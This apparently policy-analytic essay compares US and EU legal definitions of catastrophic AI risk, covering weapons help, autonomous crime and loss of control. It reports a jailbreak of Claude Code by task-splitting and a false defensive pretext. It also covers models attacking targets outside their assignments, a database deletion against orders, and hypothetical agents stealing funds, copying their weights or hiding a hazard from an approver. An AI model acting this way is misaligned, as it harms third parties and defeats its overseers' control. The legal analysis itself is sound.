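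Critics said the threshold was too high. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) pointed out that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, called it "absurdly high" in comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin also objected that the agency head would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would have to consider how a restriction would harm the developer.

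Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the threshold came directly from California law, and that it didn't free companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools. He thought the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need protection against abuse, but accepted that the bar mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

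The numbers come from California, but that is a weak defense because much less depends on them there. The claim about other tools is also only partly convincing. Liability and export controls might remain, but CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft allowed only one federal body, the Commerce Department, to suspend a model, and it would have to go to court to do so.

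The worry about abuse is better founded. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He said a president hostile to a particular company could easily misuse an emergency shutdown power. Washington used this kind of power in June, when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. Mowshowitz also takes the danger of abuse seriously, but he would let the government take a model down first and then give the company a quick challenge in court. He thinks a standard borrowed from workplace safety doesn't suit mistakes that nobody can undo.

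Both sides could point to the summer's incidents. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents leading laboratories recently disclosed had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Mowshowitz, by contrast, argues that the thresholds would not have covered the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although any reasonable person would want such an event reported.

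His argument conflates the power to block a model with the duty to report one. The threshold for blocking a model concerned the harm that might follow, so the government wouldn't have had to wait for fifty deaths. According to Cimino, the draft also required developers to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. The attack is better evidence that the power to block would have been hard to use, because officials would have had to persuade a judge that agents that had done limited damage were about to do a billion dollars' worth.

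Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) proposed new principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under these principles, according to Mynavi News, the authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society, and could halt the training or deployment of a model that had reached a certain level of capability without meeting matching standards of safety and security. To apply the capability rule, an official would compare what a model can do with how well its developer has secured it, without having to forecast a death toll.

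## Weapons and cyberattacks in the American definitions

SB 1047 focused on the result of a weapon's use or creation. Its definition of critical harm covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that led to mass casualties, if a model caused or materially enabled the harm. SB 53 focuses instead on the model's help, and covers a model that provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such a weapon. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also leaves out most cyberattacks in which a person is in charge.

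The amended text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats both clauses from SB 53 word for word, as does the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly.

### What counts as help with a weapon

SB 1047's definition applied regardless of who built the weapon or how good the model's advice was, as long as the advice materially enabled the attack. The attacker could have been a beginner, a trained chemist or a foreign government, and the advice could have been as simple as the name of a supplier who didn't vet buyers.

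The term "expert-level" in SB 53 suggests an attacker who wants to kill and may have the materials but lacks a specialist's knowledge. The statute doesn't define the term, which could describe either the quality of the advice or its effect on the person who receives it. For example, a model might teach a beginner to keep cells alive in a dish. Any laboratory technician could teach this, so the advice isn't expert in quality, but it may be what the beginner needs. Reading the term as a description of quality fits the grammar better, and it would let a developer leave such lessons out of its assessment.

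SB 53's reference to expert-level help also lets a developer test part of the definition before release, by putting hard questions to the model and having specialists grade the answers. SB 1047's definition would have required the developer to judge whether the model's advice would lead to a working weapon and an attack that killed many people. SB 53 still requires that kind of judgment, because the help must contribute to a risk of harm above the law's threshold.

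SB 53's words "creation" and "release" don't naturally cover obtaining an existing weapon. If a model planned the theft of a finished nerve agent shell, the developer could argue that the model had helped with neither. SB 1047's word "use" would have covered the attack that followed. Both bills' weapons lists omit conventional explosives, so a truck bomb built with a model's expert advice could kill hundreds of people without falling under SB 53's weapons clause. SB 1047 could still have covered it as another grave harm of comparable severity.

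The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), was the only one of these texts to address attackers explicitly. Harm by an "intervening human actor" counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. The word "probable" might have left the weapons clause with no effect. If releasing a model raised the chance of an attack from one in a million to one in a thousand, the attack would still not be a probable consequence of the release. The amended law has no such test, though developers may still argue that somebody else was responsible.

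### From a counterfactual test to an exclusion

Drafters tried several ways of leaving out cases in which a model only repeats public information.

| Text | What it left out |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | Harms that would not be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model |
| SB 1047, committee version, June 2024 | Harm from information that is otherwise publicly accessible |
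| SB 1047, final text | Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model |
| RAISE Act, first version | Nothing on this ground |
| SB 53; RAISE Act, final version | Risk from information that is public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model |

The first of these is a counterfactual test, which compares the outcome with what would happen if the attacker had no such model. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the test was part of the definition of a "hazardous capability". The definition also included abilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests would not by itself have excluded it.

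The result of the test depended on what else the attacker was assumed to have. Read literally, the draft assumed an attacker without access to any covered model, even those whose developers had shown them to be harmless. As large models became common, many tasks would have been harder without any of them. An amendment in early June 2024 therefore assumed that the attacker could still use covered models that qualified for an exemption because their developers had given reasonable assurance of safety. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, welcomed this part of the amendments because it compared a model with everything short of the state of the art. Developers still couldn't have excused a dangerous model on the grounds that another equally dangerous one was available.

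Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed dropping the test altogether. Its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), gives the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. Under the test, the bill might not have covered the robot, because its creator could just as easily have stabbed people without it. The bill's author and sponsors had meant to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee wrote an exclusion for that.

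The committee admitted that its solution was imperfect. It thought AI models would in effect inherit some of the protections of Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The wording also didn't account for online information that came from another advanced model.

SB 1047's final text dealt with only part of this second problem. Under it, information available only from other covered models did not count as public, but a small open-weight model wasn't a covered model. If the small model gave out a dangerous recipe, the developer of a large one could have argued that the recipe was already public. SB 53 closes this gap by referring to any foundation model, a term which has no compute minimum. But a web page that reposts the small model's answer is not a foundation model, so the committee's worry remains. The exclusion was added to SB 53 in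 its last amendments, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

### A plan made of public facts

Suppose a man with no training in chemistry wants to make a toxic gas and release it in a crowded station. Every fact he needs is public but scattered across old journal articles, patents and equipment manuals. He doesn't know which facts belong together, and two of them conflict. A model picks out the right ones, puts them in order and resolves the conflict. When his first attempt fails, he describes what happened, and the model identifies the step that went wrong.

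The early counterfactual test would have covered this model, because the man would probably have failed without it. The committee's version of June 2024 would have given the developer its best defense, since every fact in the plan was publicly accessible. The state could have replied that the plan was itself information that nobody had published. The final text's reference to "an ordinary person" might have helped the state a little, if only a specialist could have found some of the articles.

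Of the three exclusions, SB 53's has the best wording for the state. Dozens of scattered documents, some of them wrong, are not a finished plan in "substantially similar form". The correction is even less likely to exist elsewhere, because the man made the mistake in his own workshop. But the exclusion would probably cover a model that found one complete published recipe and translated it from Russian, even if the man could never have found the recipe himself. To apply the clause properly, a developer therefore has to test how well its model plans and troubleshoots, as well as whether it reveals anything secret.

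### Cyberattacks with and without a person in charge

SB 1047 covered a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The clause applied whether the model carried out the attack alone or a person did so by following its precise instructions. The target had to be critical infrastructure, which AGORA's copy of the bill defines as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California.

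The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, objected to the damage threshold in this clause. In comments quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it argued that developers would find $500 million of damage extremely hard to assess in early testing. A tester can see whether a model breaks into a copy of a power company's network, but the cost of a real blackout depends on the weather, the time of day and how quickly engineers restore power.

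SB 53 doesn't define "cyberattack" or limit its targets, so an attack on a chain of shops could count. But the model must act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so giving a human hacker precise instructions no longer counts, whatever damage follows. New York's first version had already taken a similar approach, with no separate clause on cyberattacks, and could cover them only as crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention.

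SB 53's findings give the example of AI-enabled hacking, which most naturally describes people using a model as a tool. The definition leaves that case out, and the legislature didn't explain the difference. It may have worried that a clause on instructions would burden models that help security engineers, who need to know how an attack works to stop it.

The condition is hard to apply when a person orders an attack but doesn't supervise it. A man might tell a model to attack a hospital group, then sleep while it carries out the attack. His order is a form of direction, but oversight, intervention and supervision all describe what somebody does once the work is under way. On that reading, SB 53 covers his attack, but wouldn't if he had stayed up and approved each step. The statute doesn't specify whose oversight matters, and a court could avoid this odd result by holding that an attacker's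 supervision of his own crime isn't "meaningful". That would stretch the word, because such supervision may well decide whether the attack succeeds.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on an operation it had detected two months earlier and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. They got past the model's safeguards by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks and telling the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.

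Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. The model also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. These figures come from the company whose product the hackers used, and outsiders can't easily check them.

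The campaign fits SB 1047's description of how a critical harm could happen quite well, because the model conducted cyberattacks and some of the targets may have been critical infrastructure. But it would not have counted as a critical harm, because Anthropic reported no deaths and nothing close to $500 million in damage.

The campaign seems to fall outside SB 53's definition both because it did too little damage and because of how it was carried out. People approved the use of stolen passwords, which is a meaningful intervention in any ordinary sense, even if the model did nine-tenths of the work. If the same group had used the same method to shut down hospitals and had killed two hundred people, the attack would have been large enough, but the few human decisions would probably still have kept it outside the cyberattack clause.

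### The evidence that models help attackers

When SB 1047 was before the Senate in April 2024, its author, Senator Scott Wiener, argued that existing models didn't yet have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs of them. A year later, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* quoted OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices.

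The best direct test of the claim about novices is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use the internet and AI models, and the other only the internet. Each group had about 77 people. Four people with AI access (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent).

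The group with AI models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. This gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly hindered people or helped them a lot. So few people finished the whole sequence that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect on it. The trial also did not include skilled attackers or the much stronger models of 2026.

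This trial is almost exactly the experiment needed to apply SB 1047's early test, because the second group shows how hard the work is without the models. Based on these results, a developer in 2025 could have said that nobody had shown the work to be "significantly more difficult" without its model. SB 53's weapons clause depends on the quality of the assistance, and a model can give answers that specialists rate highly to someone who lacks the manual skill to use them. The trial is still relevant to SB 53, because the rest of the definition requires a material contribution to the harm, but a developer can't dismiss the weapons clause just because novices failed.

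The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

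A later test by the institute is closer to SB 53's clause. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs. Nobody had asked for these attacks, which were simulated and took place with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent.

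People who consider misuse the main danger can cite real crimes and spying as well as tests. The New York sponsors listed surveillance of citizens in China, scams run from Cambodia and a "global cybercrime network", all using American models. In 2024, by contrast, the Chamber of Progress dismissed the idea of "machines run amok" as speculative fiction with no basis in reality. That dismissal looks much weaker since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but human misuse still accounts for more of the known cases. SB 53 fits this record poorly. It covers human attackers who use models for weapons, although the trial found that novices got little help. It largely leaves out human hackers, who have already used a model against real targets. The best defense of this choice is that a pathogen could kill millions of people, while few cyberattacks have killed anyone.

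### Whether existing law is enough

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047, arguing that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm" because a developer can't foresee or block every use of its model. Federal law already makes it a crime to develop biological or chemical weapons or to break into computers. It also forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, knowing that they intend to use it for a violent crime. On this view, prosecutors can already punish the harmful conduct, and a law about models adds paperwork.

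Criminal law covers the attacker, but a prison sentence does little to deter someone who expects to die or hackers who work for a foreign government. It rarely applies to the developer, which usually neither intends an attack nor knows the person planning one. Negligence law fits developers better. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, and a victim could try to use it against an AI company. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

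SB 53 duplicates less of this law than the objection suggests. It is meant to make developers plan before an attack, and it doesn't punish attackers or give victims a new right to sue. Anthropic could close the accounts behind the espionage campaign as soon as it identified them, but no American prosecutor could have acted that quickly against the hackers themselves.

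## Autonomous crime and loss of control in the American definitions

SB 1047's definition of critical harm covered a model's conduct under "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" if it would be a crime for a human and it resulted in mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. SB 53 shortened this clause and added a separate one for a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

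### Why the drafters borrowed from criminal law

An unsupervised model can cause huge losses without doing anything wrong, for example by trading so well that a rival fund collapses. If SB 1047 had counted every $500 million loss of this kind, it would have covered ordinary competition, so the drafters needed some test of wrongdoing. They could have written a new list of harmful things a model might do, but in 2024 nobody knew what belonged on it. The Penal Code already listed harmful acts, and California's legislators had been revising it for 150 years.

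The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 treated the model itself as a possible attacker. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a developer could not train a model if "an individual, or the covered model itself" might use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. The matching rule on releasing a model mentioned only individuals. The difference may be accidental, but it is consistent with a fear that a model could act before anyone released it.

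The crime clause changed several times. The two June versions below come from the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Text | Human role | Conduct that counts |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Model acts "autonomously" | Anything that would be criminal if a human did it |
| SB 1047, early June 2024 | Model acts "autonomously" | Any violation of the Penal Code that hurts a person, or steals or harms property |
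| SB 1047, committee version, June 2024 | Model acts "autonomously" | A serious or violent felony |
| SB 1047, final text | "Limited" oversight | Any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or aiding one, if it results in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss |
| SB 53 | "No meaningful" oversight | A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |

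The committee's version relied on California's lists of serious and violent felonies, which include murder, arson and robbery but not ordinary theft, however large the sum. Under that version, a model that emptied a bank's accounts without threatening anyone might not have qualified. The final text restored theft to the definition.

### Reading a guilty mind into a machine

Most serious crimes require both an act and a state of mind. A driver who kills a pedestrian commits murder if he meant to kill her, manslaughter if he was grossly careless, and perhaps no crime if she stepped out from behind a truck. But there is no accepted way to establish what a language model intends, or whether it intends anything.

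The June drafts avoided the problem by covering conduct that would be criminal if a human undertook it "with the requisite mental state", so a court would have looked at the act and assumed the mental state. This wording was very broad, because almost any act that kills someone by mistake would be murder if done on purpose. It would have covered the hospital model that confused two units of measurement, since a nurse who deliberately gave the same doses would be committing murder.

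SB 1047's final text dropped those words. It referred to a crime "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". This phrase might only have excluded offenses that need no guilty mind, in which case a court would still have assumed the state of mind for the rest. Or a court might have had to find something in the model's behavior that would show intent or recklessness in a person. Juries already infer state of mind from conduct, because they can't look inside a defendant's head. For example, a model's logs might show that it planned a transfer, split it into small sums to avoid an alarm and deleted the records. A jury would readily find that a bookkeeper who did the same had acted intentionally.

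Judging the model by its behavior is the better reading of the clause, because it excludes innocent mistakes without requiring anyone to decide whether a model has a mind. This reading would still have covered some accidents, because gross negligence means an extreme lack of care and requires no wish to hurt anyone. A nurse who gave forty patients a thousand times the normal dose without checking might well be grossly negligent. On this reading, the hospital's model could have met SB 1047's definition, although it appears to fall outside SB 53's.

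California's legislature faced a similar problem in civil law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of the bill AB 316, warned that courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blameworthiness to autonomous systems. The bill bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

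This approach suits a lawsuit, where somebody has to pay. The frontier AI laws instead use the comparison with crime to tell developers which events to plan for, and no prosecutor would charge the model. That makes the puzzle less serious in practice. A tester can put a model in charge of a simulated company's accounts and see whether it takes someone else's money, without having to settle what the model intended.

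### What SB 53 cut and what it added

SB 53's condition of "no meaningful" oversight is harder to meet than SB 1047's "limited" oversight. A daily review of a model's work by a supervisor would probably count as limited oversight, but it could still be meaningful. SB 53 also covers far fewer crimes. If a model running warehouse robots set a fire that destroyed $1.5 billion of goods and hurt nobody, SB 1047 could have covered it as arson, which SB 53 doesn't list.

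SB 1047 expressly included solicitation and aiding and abetting, so it could cover a model that paid a person to kill. SB 53 mentions neither, but the omission may matter less than it seems, because California law treats someone who aids or encourages a murder as guilty of the murder.

Theft, theft by false pretense and extortion fit a scenario in which a model gathers money and pressures people to get what it needs. Murder and assault cover the violence that might follow. Theft and extortion would be odd choices if lawmakers feared only that a model might malfunction.

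The new clause, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", lists no crimes and has no condition about human oversight. SB 53 doesn't define "evading" or "control". It also uses "loss of control" in its findings and incident rules, and "circumventing oversight mechanisms" in its duty on internal use, without explaining how the three expressions differ.

"Evading" suggests an act by the model itself. The word doesn't fit the theft of a model's weights, which takes the model out of its developer's control without any action by the model. It would also be a stretch to say that Claude evaded control in the espionage campaign of 2025, because the hackers were the ones who got around Anthropic's safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model has already given up most of its control over the model, so the control left to evade is mainly the user's.

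The word "or" means that evading either the developer or the user is enough. Suppose a criminal orders a model to copy itself to a server its developer can't reach. If the model does so, it has evaded its developer while obeying its user. If mass harm could foreseeably follow, the evasion clause could cover this, but the clause on crimes and cyberattacks could not, because a person was in charge throughout.

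### Three cases

Evasion alone is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the threshold of fifty victims or $1 billion in damage from one incident applies to it too. In the following cases, whether a risk counts as catastrophic depends on that threshold and on the wording of the pathways.

Suppose a company puts an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a payment system) in charge of its cash. It tells the agent to find $700 million for a payment due on Friday. The agent finds a supplier's banking password in an old email and uses it to steal the money from the supplier's account, and nobody checks until Monday.

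SB 1047 would have covered this theft. Oversight was limited, the loss exceeded $500 million, and using another firm's password is good evidence of what a jury would call intent. The theft also fits SB 53's list of crimes, but the loss is too small to qualify. A foreseeable risk that the agent could take $1.2 billion in one transfer would qualify. SB 53's evasion clause adds little, because the agent was still trying to carry out its user's order. One could argue that it escaped the user's control by breaking the law, but then every serious disobedience would count as evasion.

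SB 1047's definition of critical harm would not have covered a model copying its weights to a rented server and then doing nothing harmful for a year, even if the model broke a computer crime law to make the copy. The developer would still have had its own copy, and nobody would have suffered the required damage. However, the escape could have been a reportable safety incident.

A model that escapes its developer's control and then does no harm for a year meets SB 53's evasion clause on the day it escapes. Whether it poses a catastrophic risk depends on what it could foreseeably do next. It may pose such a risk all year if it can write working cyberattacks, but perhaps not if it can barely keep its server running. The developer can't treat the lack of harm as proof of safety, because a model waiting for a better opportunity would look the same from outside.

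In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a chemical plant lets an AI agent adjust the control software, and the agent asks for permission at every step. She approves all 300 changes it requests in one shift without understanding most of them. One of the changes switches off a pressure alarm, and an explosion kills 60 people.

Her oversight was limited, so SB 1047 would have covered the explosion if the agent's conduct amounted to gross negligence. SB 53 is harder to apply. A court could find that approval without understanding isn't "meaningful" oversight, but it would also have to find conduct equivalent to murder or assault, and carelessness is usually not enough for either. The agent also didn't obviously evade the engineer's control, since it asked her for approval every time. The answer might change if the agent had recorded the danger in its notes and described the change to her as routine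 maintenance.

### How researchers define loss of control

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people in charge of it, from passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising it in any meaningful way. SB 53's evasion clause covers the model that copies itself, which is an active case, but not the engineer who approves everything, which is a passive one. Passive loss of control can satisfy the oversight condition in the other clause, but only if the model also does something equivalent to a listed crime or cyberattack.

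They also report disagreement about whether losing control is itself a harm. One view is that it is, because people suffer psychologically when they can't control a system they depend on. The more common view, adopted in SB 53, is that it is a hazard, a dangerous state that may lead to harm.

Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, published the best-known attempt to sort loss of control by degree. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. It reviews 130 works and identifies 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 of the scenarios were concrete enough for a cost estimate.

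- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Their examples include an AI system that deleted a company's database despite an instruction to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
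- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The other four scenarios belong here.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is an amount of money. In 2011, US officials treated a cyberattack against data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted this figure for inflation to about $1.4 billion. They placed each event on a scale from 0 to 100:

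score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10^14)

A cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The $1.4 billion boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control scores 62, and SB 53's $1 billion threshold scores 61. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71. Measured by cost alone, SB 53 therefore covers bounded and strict loss of control, plus deviations that cost between $1 billion and $1.4 billion.

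The threshold of fifty victims is lower in dollar terms. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so 51 deaths come to less than $0.7 billion, and 51 serious injuries come to even less. An accident of that size could count under SB 53 if it came through one of the law's listed pathways, but still be classed as a deviation in the Playbook.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the Playbook's persistence criterion, so an agent that could steal $2 billion in an hour poses a catastrophic risk even if anybody could then switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report*, as Stix and colleagues quote it, is much stricter and reserves "loss of control" for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". But the Playbook measures persistence poorly because it uses the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence. It presents its boundaries as rough guides, and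 they should be read that way.

### Losing control without an escape

Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power often study how the parts of a system interact. Barrett and colleagues apply this approach to AI. In their account, people lose control when a system leaves the limits that keep it safe, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies similar methods to a laboratory that lets AI agents write its code. It defines loss of control in that setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Under this definition, a supervisor with full authority to stop the agent may still lack control if monitoring takes thirty minutes to flag a bad change, because the warning may come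 too late.

The example draws on the public documents of several developers, so it doesn't describe any real laboratory. A review of those documents found a named authority that could expand a model's deployment before an audit but none that could restrict it. Someone inside the companies may have the authority to restrict deployment, but outsiders can't confirm it.

A laboratory could lose control in this sense without any model hiding or copying itself. Reviewers might approve more code each month while reading less of it, until nobody knew which changes were safe to undo. SB 53's evasion clause doesn't naturally cover this, because no model evaded anyone. The laboratory's lack of oversight would matter under SB 53 only if a model then carried out a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a listed crime. Stix and colleagues also warn that loss of control can happen gradually, with no clear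 moment when control was lost, which fits badly with SB 53's requirement of a single incident. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that SB 53 lacks a definition complete enough to guide consistent oversight.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal definition

The most explicit American wording is in a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

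- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
- changes operational rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- operates beyond the scope that people intended;
- pursues goals other than those that people intended;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

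Only the last item mentions harm. Read literally, the others cover a chatbot that writes 120 words when asked for 100. The word "otherwise" gives a court some room to require harm for every item, but the more natural reading is that the first six count without it. The bill also defines "scheming behavior" as deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding capabilities or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. Scheming, loss of control and attempts at either are all "adverse AI incidents".

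The theft would count because the agent went beyond the intended scope of its task. The model that copied itself would also count, from the first day. The chemical plant case is less certain because the agent might have followed all of its operator's rules. The database deletion, which Stix and colleagues classify as only a deviation, would clearly count.

The bill uses this broad definition for testing, though it would be unworkable as a condition for shutting a model down. The Department of Energy would run a program to measure how likely these incidents are for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to take part before deploying such a model, and violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. Testers have good reason to record small acts of disobedience, since they may be early signs of something worse, but a report full of them could make serious loss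 of control look either commonplace or trivial.

The bill also covers much more distant scenarios than the California laws. The program would help Congress judge whether AI could escape human control or threaten humanity's existence, and would propose ways of managing "artificial superintelligence", including possible nationalization. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the bill as proposed in February 2026, and Congress has not passed it since.

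### The charge of speculation

Opponents of SB 1047 objected to regulating events that had never happened. According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic complained that an earlier version would have let the attorney general sue for negligence even if no disaster had occurred. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047* argued that liability law was a poor tool for a complex research problem, and that the bill's uncertain terms could lead to regulatory abuse.

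Researchers who take the danger seriously have supplied some of the best evidence for the sceptics. Carlucci and colleagues count no past catastrophes from loss of control. Analysts can break a cyberattack into known steps and estimate the chance of each from decades of experience, but loss of control has no established list of steps, and tests of what models are inclined to do remain immature. Without such estimates, SB 53's undefined word "material" is even harder to apply.

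Supporters replied in 2024 that waiting for proof would be too dangerous. The Assembly committee quoted a warning that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms. It described SB 1047 as an oversight framework for addressing a loss of control that might end in human extinction.

Events in 2026 provided some evidence for this reply. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment. The idea that a model might, without orders, do something that would be a crime if a person did it is no longer speculative. No model has yet done so on the scale of fifty victims or a billion dollars in damage, and these events don't show how likely that is.

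They also support the clause on autonomous crimes and cyberattacks better than the one on evasion. A tester can recognize a break-in without first defining what it means to control a model, but SB 53 gives no test for evasion. One developer could therefore count only a model that copies itself to an outside server, while another could count any attempt to avoid monitoring, and the state would have no statutory definition to use in correcting either one.

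## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, public security, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning the companies between a model's developer and the public. The definition doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or models escaping control, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

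The AI Act's definition of systemic risk suits harm that is spread across many incidents. If 400 hospitals used software built on the same model, and the model's dosing errors killed two patients at each, the 800 deaths would come from 400 separate incidents. SB 53 wouldn't count them, even if it covered accidents, because it requires the deaths to come from a single incident. The European definition has no such requirement, and this harm would affect public health and spread down the value chain, as the definition describes.

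The definition fits misuse less well. If a cult member used a model to grow a pathogen, the disease would spread from person to person, not from company to company. One answer is that the dangerous ability spreads along the value chain, because every product built on the model might give the same help. The drafters must have meant something like this, since the Act's preamble lists weapons among the risks.

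The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. EU law has defined it since 2010 as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. A bank's failure is systemic if it also brings down the bank's lenders, but not if it ruins only the shareholders. Hacker and colleagues argue that the AI Act uses the term without its original meaning, because financial regulators study how institutions affect one another, while the Act treats the risk as coming from the abilities of a single model. They prefer the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which places its duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology is.

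The Act may refer to the "Union market" because its legal basis is the EU's power to harmonize the rules of its internal market. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only economic interests, so large-scale discrimination might not count as a systemic risk because it affects trade only indirectly. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market, but they concede that the wording is inconclusive.

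This dispute matters less for catastrophes, because a pandemic or a long blackout would disrupt trade on any reading. The location of the harm could matter more, because a chemical attack in Jakarta might have no significant impact on the Union market. SB 53, by contrast, counts victims wherever they live. Under the EU rules, the provider would still have to consider whether somebody could use the same model for an attack in Europe.

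### What makes a risk "specific"

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Systemic risks must be specific to these capabilities, and Hacker and colleagues identify three ways to read that condition.

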